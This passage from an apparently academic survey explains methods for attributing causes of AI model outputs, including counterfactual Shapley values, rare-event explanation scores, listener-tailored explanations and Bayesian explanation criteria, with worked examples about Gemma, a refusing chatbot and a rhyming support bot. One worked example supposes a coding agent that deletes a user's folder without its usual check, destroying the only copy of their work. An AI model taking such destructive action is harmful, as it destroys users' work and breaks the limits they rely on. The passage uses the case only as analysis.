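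Droop and colleagues tested this kind of model on 284 people, who explained outcomes such as a contestant passing a cookery test. They knew how often each event usually happened. When both observed causes were present and the contestant passed, participants were more likely to choose the rarer one. But abnormality was not the only influence on their choices. In 61% of cases, they chose causes they had to infer over causes they had seen, more often than the model predicted. The researchers suggest that people like to pass on what they have worked out.

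### Comparing an event with what usually happens

Measuring the effect of a fact requires comparing it with an alternative, called the baseline. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) draws the baseline at random from what usually happens, so abnormal causes automatically get higher scores.

Let u be the actual context and u′ a context drawn from the usual distribution. The natural total effect of a set of variables Z on an outcome Y is

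NTE(Z, Y) = average over u′ of [Y(u) − Y_Z(u′)(u)]

The first term is the actual outcome, and the second is the outcome there would have been in the same context if the variables in Z had taken their values from u′. If the actual context is partly unknown, Lee and colleagues also average over the contexts that fit the evidence.

For one yes-or-no fact that is independent of everything else in the context, the formula becomes very simple. Suppose X = 1 and Y = 1. With probability P(X = 1), the random baseline is also 1, so nothing changes and the difference is 0. With probability P(X = 0), the baseline is 0. The difference is then 1 if the outcome would not have happened without X, and 0 if it would have happened anyway. Averaging these gives

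score = P(X = 0) × P(Y would have been 0 without X, given what happened)

The score is the effect of the fact times the probability that the fact would have been absent. The second factor is the probability of necessity, which is the but-for test when the context is fully known. If lightning occurs 1% of the time and oxygen is present 99% of the time, lightning scores 0.99 and oxygen scores 0.01.

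Because the formula multiplies the two factors, an unusual fact that made no difference, such as the rain animation around randomNum, scores 0.

### Sharing the score among several causes

If either of two phrases is enough to trigger a refusal, deleting one leaves the other in place, so scoring one fact at a time would give both phrases 0. Lee and colleagues therefore compute the natural total effect of every set of facts and divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

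The calculation starts with the actual facts and replaces them with baseline values one at a time, in a random order. Each fact gets credit for the change in the outcome when it is replaced. The average credit over all orders is the fact's counterfactual Shapley value. In the forest fire example, with the same frequencies as before, lightning gets 0.985 and oxygen 0.005. These sum to 0.990, the natural total effect of changing both.

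In the refusal example, replacing the first phrase never changes the output, and the second phrase gets all the credit if the baseline lacks both. Each phrase comes second in half of the orders, so they share the credit equally. If half of all requests contain "kill the child" and 1% contain "execute the parent", the baseline lacks both with a probability of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and each phrase scores about 0.25. The model that Droop and colleagues used instead gives more credit to the common phrase. Counterfactual Shapley values therefore match people's preference for lightning over oxygen, but not their preference for the normal cause when either cause is enough.

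Lee and colleagues set three requirements for a score like this:

- Admissibility: a fact scores 0 if changing it could not have affected the outcome in any situation that fits the evidence.
- Explanatory power: a fact gets a score other than 0 whenever some admissible method would give it one.
- Normality: if a fact that helped bring about the outcome becomes rarer while its effects stay the same, its score goes up.

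Counterfactual Shapley values provably meet all three, except in rare cases where a fact's positive and negative effects cancel out exactly. Reporting the variance of the effects as well as their average fixes this.

More familiar scores violate the admissibility requirement. Suppose Alice gets a flu shot and still catches the flu. The shot sometimes prevents flu and never causes it, so it played no part in her illness. Lee and colleagues compare their method with observational Shapley values, which are based on correlations in data, and interventional Shapley values, which are based on the average effect of setting a variable. In their example, both give the shot a score of −0.81, because it greatly lowers the risk of flu on average. Their counterfactual version gives it 0, because it made no difference to Alice.

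### Tests on image classifiers

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on coloured handwritten digits. The colour was strongly correlated with the digit, except that every zero was white. One classifier used the coloured images, while another converted each image to greyscale first and so could not use colour. Observational Shapley values were the same for both classifiers. Interventional values correctly gave colour no credit in the greyscale classifier, but in the other classifier they gave colour credit for white zeros, where changing the hue changes nothing. The counterfactual method gave a range of possible values, and for white zeros the range always included 0.

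The second test used photos of faces and two classifiers that predicted whether a person's mouth was open. People often open their mouths when they smile, so a classifier can learn to rely on the smile. The researchers reweighted the training data for one classifier to remove this correlation. For a photo of Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed, the smile should not have affected that classifier. Observational and interventional values both gave the smile a positive score, while its counterfactual value was indistinguishable from 0. The researchers then took 20 images for each combination of smiling or not and mouth open or closed. Only the counterfactual values reliably distinguished the two classifiers on images of people smiling with closed mouths or not smiling with open mouths.

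These results are good evidence for admissibility, but they provide little evidence about normality. Neither experiment made a cause rarer while keeping its effect the same, and nobody asked users whether the rankings helped them. The researchers judged the scores against their own expectations. They had also built the causal models that generated the images, so they could calculate the correct values.

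In practice, the causal model is usually unknown. Lee and colleagues prove that, without causal assumptions, nothing can be learned about the counterfactual Shapley values from observational data on yes-or-no variables. This is less of a problem when the facts are parts of a prompt, because an engineer can change them and rerun the AI model. But the score also depends on how common each fact usually is, which can't be learned from these reruns.

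### When the output itself is rare

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, ask what would make a rare event likely. To do this, they first need a measure of how rare it is. The probability of the exact event does not work well for text, because any particular 500-word answer is extremely improbable. An outlier score instead uses a feature τ of the event, such as length, and measures how often that feature is at least as extreme:

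S(x) = −log P(τ(X) ≥ τ(x))

If one answer in 10,000 mentions goblins five times or more, an answer with five mentions has an outlier score of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. A score of 5 means about one case in 148 is at least as extreme.

Haghighat and Janzing then use an explanation score, which Oesterle and colleagues proposed in 2025, to measure how much of this rarity a cause removes:

explanation score = 1 − log P(y | do(x)) / log P(y)

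Here do(x) means an intervention that sets the cause to x. The score is 1 if the intervention makes the outcome certain, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the outcome less likely.

Because of the logarithm, very rare causes get much more of the credit than Lee and colleagues give them. Suppose an output occurs only when two independent facts are both present, one with a probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

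| | Fact with probability 1 in 100 | Fact with probability 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Shapley value | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Explanation score | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The counterfactual Shapley values are almost equal because both facts would usually be absent, and a probability of absence cannot exceed 1. The explanation score separates them because the output is ten million times more likely after introducing the rarer fact than after introducing the more common one. Haghighat and Janzing prefer this because they want explanations that hold for many cases, and the more common fact almost never leads to the output.

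The explanation score doesn't include a separate but-for test. If the output is rare, any cause that makes it much more likely was probably necessary, since another sufficient cause is unlikely to have also been present. If the cause is unconfounded and never makes the output less likely, the probability of necessity is provably at least 1 − P(y)^s, where P(y) is the probability of the output and s is the explanation score. For a one-in-a-million output and a cause that scores 0.5, this bound is 0.999.

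### Scoring a chain of events

People often explain an unexpected event with a story in which one thing leads to another. Haghighat and Janzing call such a story a causal pathway. Its root causes are the events that the story leaves unexplained, and everything else should follow from the events before it. The pathway explanation score measures whether this is so:

pathway score = 1 − log P(all events in the pathway | do(root causes)) / log P(final event)

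A story therefore scores badly if it explains the output through intermediate steps that were themselves unlikely.

Their worked example has four events, each of which can happen only if the previous one has. Suppose, using their probabilities, that a coding agent destroys a user's work in the following way:

| Event | Probability given the previous event | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
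| The name of a folder contains a strange character | 1 in 1,000 | 3/8 |
| The agent's script targets the wrong folder | 1 | 0 |
| The agent deletes that folder without its usual check | 1 in 1,000 | 3/8 |
| The folder held the only copy of the work | 1 in 100 | 2/8 |

The probability of the whole chain is 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. The strange character accounts for three of the eight factors of ten, so it contributes 3/8. The script's error contributes nothing, because it was bound to happen once the character was there. The missing check counts as a root cause even though it comes third, because nothing earlier in the chain made it likely.

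The contributions add up, so the best root causes are easy to find. A greedy procedure starts with no root causes and repeatedly adds the event that raises the score most. Here it picks the strange character and the missing check, in either order, for a score of 3/4. Adding the lack of another copy would raise the score to 1 but lengthen the explanation. For a fixed set of events, the procedure finds the best set of root causes of any given size without trying every combination. It therefore needs much less computation than an exact search for minimal sets of actual causes, but someone must first list the events and work out how they are connected.

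### How data can refute an explanation

Anyone who proposes a causal pathway makes a claim about which steps were unusual and which went as expected. Data from ordinary operation can show that the claim is wrong.

The simplest check compares how common the proposed cause and the output are. A common event cannot by itself make a much rarer one likely. Suppose someone explains a one-in-a-million output entirely by a phrase that appears in one prompt in 100. Even if the output never occurs without the phrase, it occurs in only one in 10,000 prompts that contain it. Haghighat and Janzing prove that the score of this explanation cannot exceed 1/3. An engineer can make this comparison from logs, without running experiments.

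A second check adds up how surprising all the supposedly ordinary steps were. Let L be the sum of −log P(event | the events that cause it) over the m events in the pathway that are not root causes. If these steps really went as expected, the probability that L is at least c is no more than

e^(−c) × (1 + c + c²/2! + … + c^(m−1)/(m−1)!)

This assumes that a more extreme cause never makes an extreme effect less likely. Suppose someone blames the lost work on the strange character alone. The other three events then have an L of about 11.5 and the bound is about 0.0008, so it is hard to believe they were all ordinary. If the missing check is also a root cause, two events remain, L is about 4.6, and the bound is about 0.056, so there is little reason left to reject the explanation.

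For the third check, which tests consistency, Haghighat and Janzing asked Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to write a plausible story of how an imaginary person in the United States became homeless. In the story, schizophrenia led in turn to losing several jobs, being evicted, having no family support and becoming homeless long-term. In separate conversations, they asked the same model how likely each step was given the one before. It estimated these probabilities at 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the overall probability of long-term homelessness at 0.0005. The story scored only 0.29 on this check.

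The weakest step was from eviction to having no family support. In the story, a threatening incident during a psychotic episode caused the man's break with his sibling, so his illness explains the lack of support far better than the eviction does. The check therefore found a real gap. However, the researchers chose the example because it was instructive, and both the story and the probabilities came from the same model. If the model had been consistently wrong about homelessness, the story could still have scored well. Haghighat and Janzing warn that a high score does not prove that the causal structure is right.

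### Normal compared with what?

All of these scores need a reference distribution, which is the set of cases used to decide what counts as usual. For a forest, weather records are an obvious choice. For a language model, the reference distribution might be its training data, last month's requests from all users, one company's requests, or a set of edited versions of a single prompt. The analyst has to choose one, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of causes.

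In the randomNum case, we can count the names max and min as one fact and the lack of an instruction to look for bugs as another. When Gemma was given such an instruction, the mistake no longer appeared in most samples. If the mistake appears in most samples only when both facts are present, and the two facts are independent, their counterfactual Shapley values depend on where the prompt came from. The frequencies below are invented, but the prompt, model and output are the same in both columns.

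| | General coding assistant | Tool for reviewing random-number code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the names max and min | 5% | 80% |
| Prompts with no instruction to look for bugs | 95% | 10% |
| Score of the names | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Score of the missing instruction | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The names are unusual in the general assistant, whereas the missing instruction is unusual in the review tool, because nearly every prompt there asks for bugs. Both rankings are reasonable for the people who run those products. But a user who sees only "the main cause was the missing instruction" can't tell that the answer would have been different in another product.

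The reference distribution also determines what replaces an abnormal fact. Replacing max and min with a and b almost eliminated Gemma's mistake, but replacing them with upper and lower left it in more than half of the samples. If most programmers who avoid max and min use upper and lower, the usual effect of the names max and min is much smaller than the comparison with a and b suggests. A researcher who picks the replacement names by hand is choosing a reference distribution, perhaps without noticing.

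Scores based on rarity also work poorly when a model's usual behaviour surprises people. Gemma made its mistake in 87% of samples, which gives the mistake an outlier score of only 0.14. The correct answer would score at least 2, so by this measure it is the output that needs explaining.

Using a wider reference distribution makes the mistake rare, but only because the question itself is rare. Suppose one request in a million asks about this script. The mistake about randomNum then has a probability of slightly less than one in a million, and "the user asked about this script" gets an explanation score of 0.99. This correctly explains why this output appeared among a million others, but someone who expected Gemma to get the arithmetic right already knows what the user asked. They would need a reference distribution of similar questions about short functions, and even then the mistake would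 be rare only if Gemma usually answered such questions correctly.

Abnormality is harder still to judge for causes in training, because there may be no frequencies to use. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality was clearly unusual among its responses, but there is no large set of similar training runs to show how unusual the training reward behind the goblins was. A company trains few models, and each differs from the others in many ways. A developer could still call the reward abnormal because it broke a rule, for example that a reward for style should not favour particular words.

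## Favouring causes the asker did not expect

A common fact can still be new to the person asking. Programmers use the names max and min all the time, but the programmer who wrote the rain animation may never have suspected that these names could cause errors in Gemma's output. Conversely, a user who typed a very strange prompt already knows what was strange about it. Several accounts of explanation therefore rank causes by what the asker believed rather than by how common the causes are. On this view, the best explanation is the cause that most improves the asker's beliefs.

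### Surprise as the reason for asking

Gärdenfors held that people ask for explanations of things they know but did not expect. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out his definition in detail before criticising it. Someone who has read Gemma's answer is certain that it gave the wrong range, so nothing they learn can make this more probable. An explanation instead has to raise the probability that they would have given to the wrong range before reading the answer. A fact X explains an event E if

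Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E) and Pr(X) < 1

Pr represents the asker's current beliefs, and Pr⁻ those beliefs with E removed and as little else changed as possible. The condition Pr(X) < 1 rules out anything the asker already knows.

Gärdenfors measured explanatory power by the difference between Pr⁻(E | X) and Pr⁻(E). For a single event, this ranks candidates in the same order as Pr⁻(E | X) alone. Chajewska and Halpern prefer the ratio of the two probabilities, and the choice matters when comparing different events. Raising a probability from 0.500001 to 0.51 changes little, while raising it from 0.000001 to 0.01 makes an extremely unlikely event far more likely. Both differences are about 0.01, but the ratios are about 1.02 and 10,000.

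The logarithm of this ratio is the amount of surprisal that the explanation removes, where surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability someone gave to a fact before learning it. A cause cannot remove more surprisal than it had itself, because Pr⁻(E | X) can never exceed Pr⁻(E) / Pr⁻(X). Suppose the asker thought there was a 5% chance that Gemma would get the range wrong. Learning a fact they considered 90% likely could raise this to 5.6% at most, but learning one they considered 10% likely could raise it to 50%. So although the definition refers only to surprise at the output, it favours causes that the asker did not expect.

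The condition Pr(X) < 1, like Halpern and Pearl's non-triviality condition, rules out as an explanation every fact in a prompt that the asker can see. Gärdenfors allowed for causes the asker already knows by letting explanations include general statistics. Someone who knows that a man with lung cancer worked with asbestos can still learn from the fact that 70% of people who do such work develop the disease. For Gemma, the equivalent statistic would be that it misstates the range in 87% of samples when the parameters have these names.

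But that statistic would raise the reader's probability just as much if the names had no effect. A falling barometer likewise predicts rain without causing it. Chajewska and Halpern think the asbestos statistic satisfies people only because everyone assumes that asbestos causes cancer. They therefore require an explanation to include the relevant part of the causal model, unless the asker already knows it. In Gemma's case, the relevant part is that renaming the parameters almost eliminates the error.

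They also distinguish explaining a fact from explaining a belief. A falling barometer does not explain a storm, but it may well explain why someone thinks there is one. The distinction matters for AI models because many of their outputs are claims about the world. If a forecasting model unexpectedly predicts a storm, "Why a storm?" could be about the weather or about the prediction. The barometer reading in the model's input explains only the prediction.

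In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) argue that a definition of a good explanation must take into account both counterfactuals and how strongly the asker already believed each fact that someone could offer. They use their definition to examine why good explanations of language models' outputs are hard to produce.

The randomNum case suggests that an explanation cannot always take a reader's prior beliefs into account, because a reader who knows everything in the prompt may never have formed any about Gemma's activations or training data.

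### Choosing an answer for a particular listener

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) treat an explanation as part of a conversation between a speaker and a listener. They agree with Chajewska and Halpern that an explanation has to be about causes, but argue that most other qualities people look for in one follow from its usefulness to the listener.

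The listener considers several situations possible, each consisting of a causal model and a context, and gives each a prior probability. "E because X" means that X is an actual cause of E. A listener who takes this statement literally discards every situation in which it is false and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

The listener also has to choose an action, and the reward for each action depends on the actual situation. The speaker knows the situation and picks the answer that will lead the listener to the most rewarding action, after subtracting the cost of producing and understanding the answer. A more sophisticated listener anticipates this and considers why the speaker gave this answer rather than another. The goodness of an answer m is

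Goodness(m) = (expected reward after hearing m) − (expected reward with no explanation)

Both rewards are for the situation that actually holds. A negative score means that the listener would have been better off without the answer.

One example is the chatbot that refuses requests containing either "kill the child" or "execute the parent". The programmer can see that both phrases are in the request but does not know the rule. Suppose the programmer thinks there is a 70% chance that only "kill the child" triggers refusals, a 10% chance that only "execute the parent" does, and a 20% chance that either does. The programmer has to decide what to delete. An answer is worth 1 if the programmer deleted nothing unnecessary and 0 if they deleted too much, and another refusal is worth −1.

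| | Only "kill the child" triggers refusals (70%) | Only "execute the parent" does (10%) | Either does (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "kill the child" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Delete "execute the parent" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the programmer has no explanation, deleting "kill the child" has the highest expected reward, at 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4. The programmer deletes it and gets another refusal, for an actual reward of −1.

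Suppose an engineer who knows the rule can mention only one phrase. If the engineer blames "kill the child", the programmer becomes more confident in the original suspicion, makes the same edit and gets the same refusal. This answer is true but has a goodness of 0. If the engineer blames "execute the parent", the programmer rules out the 70% possibility. The chance that either phrase alone triggers refusals rises to two in three, so the programmer deletes both phrases and gets a reward of 1. This answer has a goodness of 1 − (−1) = 2.

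The two phrases play identical causal roles and have the same degree of responsibility, but the one the programmer did not suspect is the far better answer. If the programmer had suspected "execute the parent" instead, the scores would be reversed. The fuller answer, that either phrase was enough, also has a goodness of 2, so the engineer should prefer the shorter one if there is any penalty for length. The calculation follows Harding and colleagues in counting each phrase as a cause by itself, which Halpern's modified definition does not do.

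### When a true answer doesn't help

Two equally informative answers may not be equally useful. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not how they relate to fires. He considers four causal models equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. In fact, a fire needs both. Bob is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof.

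"Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of the four models, but Bob's decision depends only on whether thatch can cause fires. Replacing the roof has a reward of 0, and keeping it has a reward of 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise. A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof after either answer, so which answer he hears affects his choice only if he sometimes chooses the worse action. Harding and colleagues model this with a rationality parameter. When it is 1 and Bob takes answers literally, he replaces the roof 62% of the time with no explanation, 73% after the thatch answer, and 58% after the drought answer. The true answer about the drought therefore leaves him slightly worse off than no answer.

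But a cause the asker already knows can be worth repeating. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. He thinks it equally likely that the lateness was enough by itself and that it took both. He gets a reward of 1 for apologising for the right things and −1 for getting the apology wrong. Alice has time to mention only one cause, and she says, "Because you were late."

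Taken literally, Alice's answer tells Bob nothing new. But if the birthday had mattered, she would have mentioned it, since he already knew about the lateness. He can therefore infer that it didn't matter and apologise only for being late. His expected reward rises from 0 to 1, so the answer has a goodness of 1. Harding and colleagues conclude that citing something unknown should not be a strict requirement for explanations, as it is in Gärdenfors's account.

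Bob can draw this inference only because Alice chose her answer with him in mind. If an explanation tool always reports the highest-scoring word in a prompt, its user cannot conclude that the other words were unimportant to their question, because the tool would have reported the same word whatever the user already knew.

Often the speaker does not know what the listener wants to do. In that case, Harding and colleagues suppose that the listener wants to control the outcome in general. They model this as a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks a variable to intervene on and wins whenever changing it would change the outcome, with contexts weighted by probability. If lightning occurs on 1% of days and oxygen is present 99.9% of the time, a listener who picks lightning wins 99.9% of the time and one who picks oxygen wins 1% of the time. The speaker should therefore mention the lightning.

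Suppose that half of all requests to the chatbot contain "kill the child" and 1% contain "execute the parent". Adding or removing "kill the child" changes whether the chatbot refuses unless the other phrase is present, so a player who picks it wins 99% of the time. A player who picks "execute the parent" wins 50% of the time. The manipulation game thus reproduces people's preference for the rare cause of a fire and the common cause of an outcome that either cause could produce. However, the phrase that helped the programmer was "execute the parent", the worse choice in the game. The programmer already suspected "kill the child" and wanted to fix one request, while players win by controlling refusals in general.

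A score for an explanation therefore means little without a stated purpose. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) similarly note that researchers commonly evaluate model explanations by properties only weakly connected to how people use them. They propose valuing an explanation by the expected improvement it makes possible on a specified decision task. One of their measures is an upper limit on how well any agent could perform with the explanation, which would identify explanations that could not help even an ideal user.

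### Ranking explanations by probability alone

Engineers often know the probabilities in a system without knowing what the asker wants to do. Several older criteria use only the probabilities, which they take from a Bayesian network. This is a graph with one node for each variable, arrows from some variables to others, and no loops. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete assignment:

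p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

*Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013) describes the main criteria. Below, o is the observed event and h is a hypothesis, an assignment of values to unobserved variables.

The most probable explanation, which Judea Pearl proposed in 1988, gives a value to every unobserved variable and maximises

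p(h | o)

Requiring an explanation to assign a value to every variable can produce absurd results. In an example of Pearl's that Chajewska and Halpern retell, a patient with a certain symptom has an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of having a fatal disease, so "healthy" is the best explanation. Suppose the model also includes a variable for where the patient will go on holiday if healthy, with eight equally likely destinations. Each combination of good health and a destination then has a probability of only 10%, so the fatal disease becomes the best explanation. A language model has a vast number of internal variables, most of them irrelevant to any given question, so this would be a serious problem for a criterion that required a value for every one.

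The most relevant explanation, from Yuan and Lu, can leave variables out. It maximises the probability of the event under the hypothesis, relative to its probability under the alternatives:

p(o | h) / Σ p(o | h′), where the sum is over every other hypothesis h′

In this form, the criterion cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that both guarantee the event. Pacer and colleagues equate the criterion with a statistical measure called the generalized Bayes factor, which can distinguish between them because it divides by the probability of the event if the hypothesis is false. That probability depends on how likely each alternative hypothesis was beforehand.

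A causal explanation tree, from Nielsen and colleagues, builds an explanation one variable at a time. If o is the only observation, each step adds the variable X with the greatest causal information flow to the event's variable, O:

Σₓ p(x | do(h)) Σₒ p(o | do(x), do(h)) log [p(o | do(x), do(h)) / p(o | do(h))]

Here h is the explanation so far, and the sums run over the possible values of X and O. The formula measures how much setting X would tell someone about O. Pacer and colleagues compare it to pouring dye into a river. The dye colours only the water downstream, whereas in still water it would eventually spread everywhere, as ordinary correlation does. The process stops when no remaining variable adds enough information, and the finished explanation receives the score

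log [p(o | do(h)) / p(o)]

This is the logarithm of Chajewska and Halpern's version of explanatory power, but with the hypothesis set by intervention.

Chajewska and Halpern use a bag of coins to show how much the choice of criterion matters. Of 100 coins, 99 land heads 90% of the time and one lands tails 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets tails. The probability of tails was 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108.

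| | Coin biased towards heads | Coin biased towards tails |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation: p(h \| o) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Most relevant explanation | 0.11 | 9 |
| Causal explanation tree (natural log) | −0.08 | 2.12 |
| Explanatory power: p(o \| h) / p(o) | 0.93 | 8.33 |
| Prior probability | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The coin that landed tails was probably one of the 99 biased towards heads. But that bias doesn't explain the result, and wouldn't count as an explanation under Gärdenfors's definition, because it makes tails less likely. The tails-biased coin would explain the result very well, but it probably wasn't the one tossed. An engineer faces a similar choice when a chatbot produces something bizarre. Nearly all outputs come from ordinary sampling, which makes this one improbable, while a corrupted system prompt would make it likely but almost never occurs.

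Multiplying explanatory power by the prior probability gives the posterior, p(h | o), so the most probable explanation already combines the two. Chajewska and Halpern think multiplication loses important information, so they keep both numbers and rank one explanation at least as good as another only if it is at least as high on both. Adding an irrelevant fact to an explanation makes it worse, because the prior falls while the explanatory power stays the same. The coins are incomparable, and so are "it rained" and "it rained and was very windy" as explanations of why a sheltered patch of lawn is wet, because adding the wind raises the explanatory power but lowers the prior.

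In such cases, they would show the user both explanations. They add that a wide gap between explanatory power and prior probability might indicate that the causal model or the prior is wrong. This seems sensible for an engineer who can investigate further. The engineer could often find out from a chatbot's logs whether the system prompt was corrupted. It is less helpful to someone who needs a single answer, because the ordering does not provide one when the criteria disagree.

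### What people choose when they know the probabilities

Researchers had mostly defended these criteria with their own intuitions, which conflicted. Nielsen and colleagues used one network to argue for causal explanation trees, and Yuan and Lu used another to argue for the most relevant explanation. Pacer and colleagues gave both networks to ordinary people in two experiments.

One network involves a disease, a genetic risk factor and a vaccination. The other is a circuit in which current can flow if gate A fails, or if gate B fails along with C or D. The researchers presented each network as a story about either alien diseases or the ecology of lakes. In one version of the circuit, a fever requires two proteins. Disease A produces both, disease B produces one, and diseases C and D each produce the other. Participants learned how many aliens out of 1,000 had each disease and then had to explain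 a case of fever. "A", "B and C" and "B and D" all guarantee the fever, so participants could not choose between them by comparing how probable each makes it.

In the first experiment, people gave the explanation they considered best. The researchers recruited 188 people and analysed the answers of 109, excluding those who failed comprehension checks or did not properly complete the study. In the second experiment, people rated explanations that the researchers supplied. In both experiments, causal explanation trees and the most relevant explanation fitted people's judgements better than the most probable explanation did. Both methods also did better than explanation trees, an earlier method that uses ordinary correlation to choose variables and ranks the results by posterior probability.

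The two criteria that did better measure how much more likely a hypothesis makes the event, while the two that did worse rank hypotheses by their probability given the event. The results therefore support Gärdenfors's idea that an explanation should make its event less surprising. They are weaker evidence for tailoring explanations to the asker, because Pacer and colleagues taught participants the probabilities, so people given the same story had much the same information. No participant had to explain an event to someone with different beliefs.

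### Working out what the asker expected

To tailor an explanation, the explainer first has to work out what the asker believed. The why-question is a clue, because people seldom ask why something happened if they expected it. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people use this clue to infer the foil, the outcome the asker expected instead.

Their 200 participants read 15 short stories, which were three variations on each of five scenarios. In one, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. One group of participants chose what the asker meant from three options, such as why Sally opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups saw the same alternatives but answered different questions:

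- Prior expectation: what could happen next? This group did not know what Sally had done.
- Closeness: which alternative is closest to what happened?
- Hindsight expectation: what could have happened instead?

The researchers then compared how often people chose each alternative as the foil. These choices correlated at 0.58 with prior expectation, 0.62 with closeness and 0.82 with hindsight expectation. Hindsight expectation alone accounted for 67% of the variation, about twice as much as either of the others.

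In the story about Frank, people who do not yet know what happened may expect Frank to act, since he is the one who wants cooler air. Once they learn that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she also wanted to cool the room, perhaps as a favour to Frank. The natural question is then why she didn't use the air conditioning. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people infer the foil by considering what would surprise the asker once the outcome is known. This interpretation is reasonable, but the hindsight group answered a question about what could have happened, not about surprise or the asker.

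The finding also complicates Gärdenfors's account. He evaluates an explanation against the asker's beliefs with the event removed, which is closer to prior expectation than to hindsight. If people understand why-questions as these results suggest, the event helps determine which alternative needs ruling out, so an explainer who considers only what the asker would have predicted beforehand could pick the wrong foil. The evidence is limited, though, because hindsight and prior expectation were highly correlated (0.86), and participants chose foils from a fixed list rather than coming up with their own.

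Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models. They sampled 50 responses for each story and question, and each model had to reply with a single letter.

| | Stories in which the model's most common foil matched people's | Variation in the model's foil choices that its own hindsight answers accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
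| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% |

With three options, random guessing would match people's choice in about 5 of 15 stories, so Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance. The two larger models often agreed with people on the most likely foil, but their overall spread of choices differed from people's much more than two halves of the participants differed from each other. In a stricter test, which predicted individual choices rather than percentages, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's foils better than assuming all three options were equally likely. For people, hindsight expectation easily did better than that assumption.

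Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil, meaning the alternative they have in mind. The results may not hold for newer models or for models that can reason before they answer.

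## Whether surprise should change the ranking

Even when a user states the foil, whoever answers still has to decide how much to favor surprising causes. Ranking causes by effect alone may put one the user could have guessed at the top. Favoring surprising causes makes this less likely, but may lead the answer to start with one that barely mattered.

### Three facts and two askers

The following case is constructed, and its numbers are invented. A support chatbot answers a billing question in rhyming verse, and it does so in 90% of samples from the same prompt. An engineer who has not yet read the prompt asks why. There are three candidate explanations:

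- Fact A: the system prompt asks for a playful tone.
- Fact B: the customer pasted a song lyric into the message.
- Fact C: the message ends with a stray tab character.

We assume that the three facts occur independently and that the engineer's beliefs match how often each fact occurs in prompts. The score in the table is a fact's effect multiplied by the probability that the fact would have been absent. For a single independent fact, this equals the natural total effect.

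| | A: playful tone | B: song lyric | C: stray tab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the engineer gave to the fact | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Behaviour rate without the fact | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Effect | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Score for the engineer | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.0475 |

The order is A, B, C by effect but B, C, A by score. The score ranks C, the nearly inert tab, above A, the instruction that does the most to produce the rhymes. A's effect is 16 times as large as C's, but C was 19 times as likely to be absent. Using surprisal in place of the probability of absence makes this worse, because effect times surprisal in bits is about 0.22 for C and only 0.06 for A.

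The score measures how far each fact moved this case away from the usual one, which is a sensible thing to measure. Nearly every prompt asks for a playful tone, so swapping in a typical system prompt would usually leave the rhymes in place. But an engineer who wants the rhyming to stop should change the request for a playful tone first.

Suppose the customer who pasted the lyric asks the same question, gives B a probability of 0.99, and otherwise agrees with the engineer. B's score falls to 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006, and the order becomes C, A, B. The best answer for the customer is apparently the tab, which changes the behaviour rate by five points.

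The customer's beliefs also no longer match the usual frequencies. Song lyrics are still rare in billing questions, so B is as abnormal as before, although the customer already knows about it. One number could represent both abnormality and surprise for the engineer, but a ranking for the customer has to use one or the other.

### What a cut-off repairs

A simple remedy is to discard every cause with an effect of less than 15 points before ranking the rest. This removes C, so the engineer gets B followed by A, and the customer gets A followed by B. Surprise still affects the order, but only among causes that made a substantial difference.

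The cut-off also removes effects that may not be real. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt, C's effect amounts to one or two responses, which is well within sampling noise. Multiplying by surprise is risky because a prompt contains many unusual details, most of which have no effect. At a behaviour rate of 0.90, even a 15-point cut-off will let through a fact with no effect about once in 40 tests, and if that fact is rare, it will rank near the top.

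Two problems remain. A rare fact with an effect of 0.20 would score 0.19 for the engineer and still outrank A, which has four times the effect. The cut-off can also discard real causes if the engineer tests facts one at a time. In the two-phrase refusal, for example, each phrase alone would fall below 15 points, so the engineer has to apply the cut-off to sets of facts as well as single ones.

### Criteria that count improbability against an explanation

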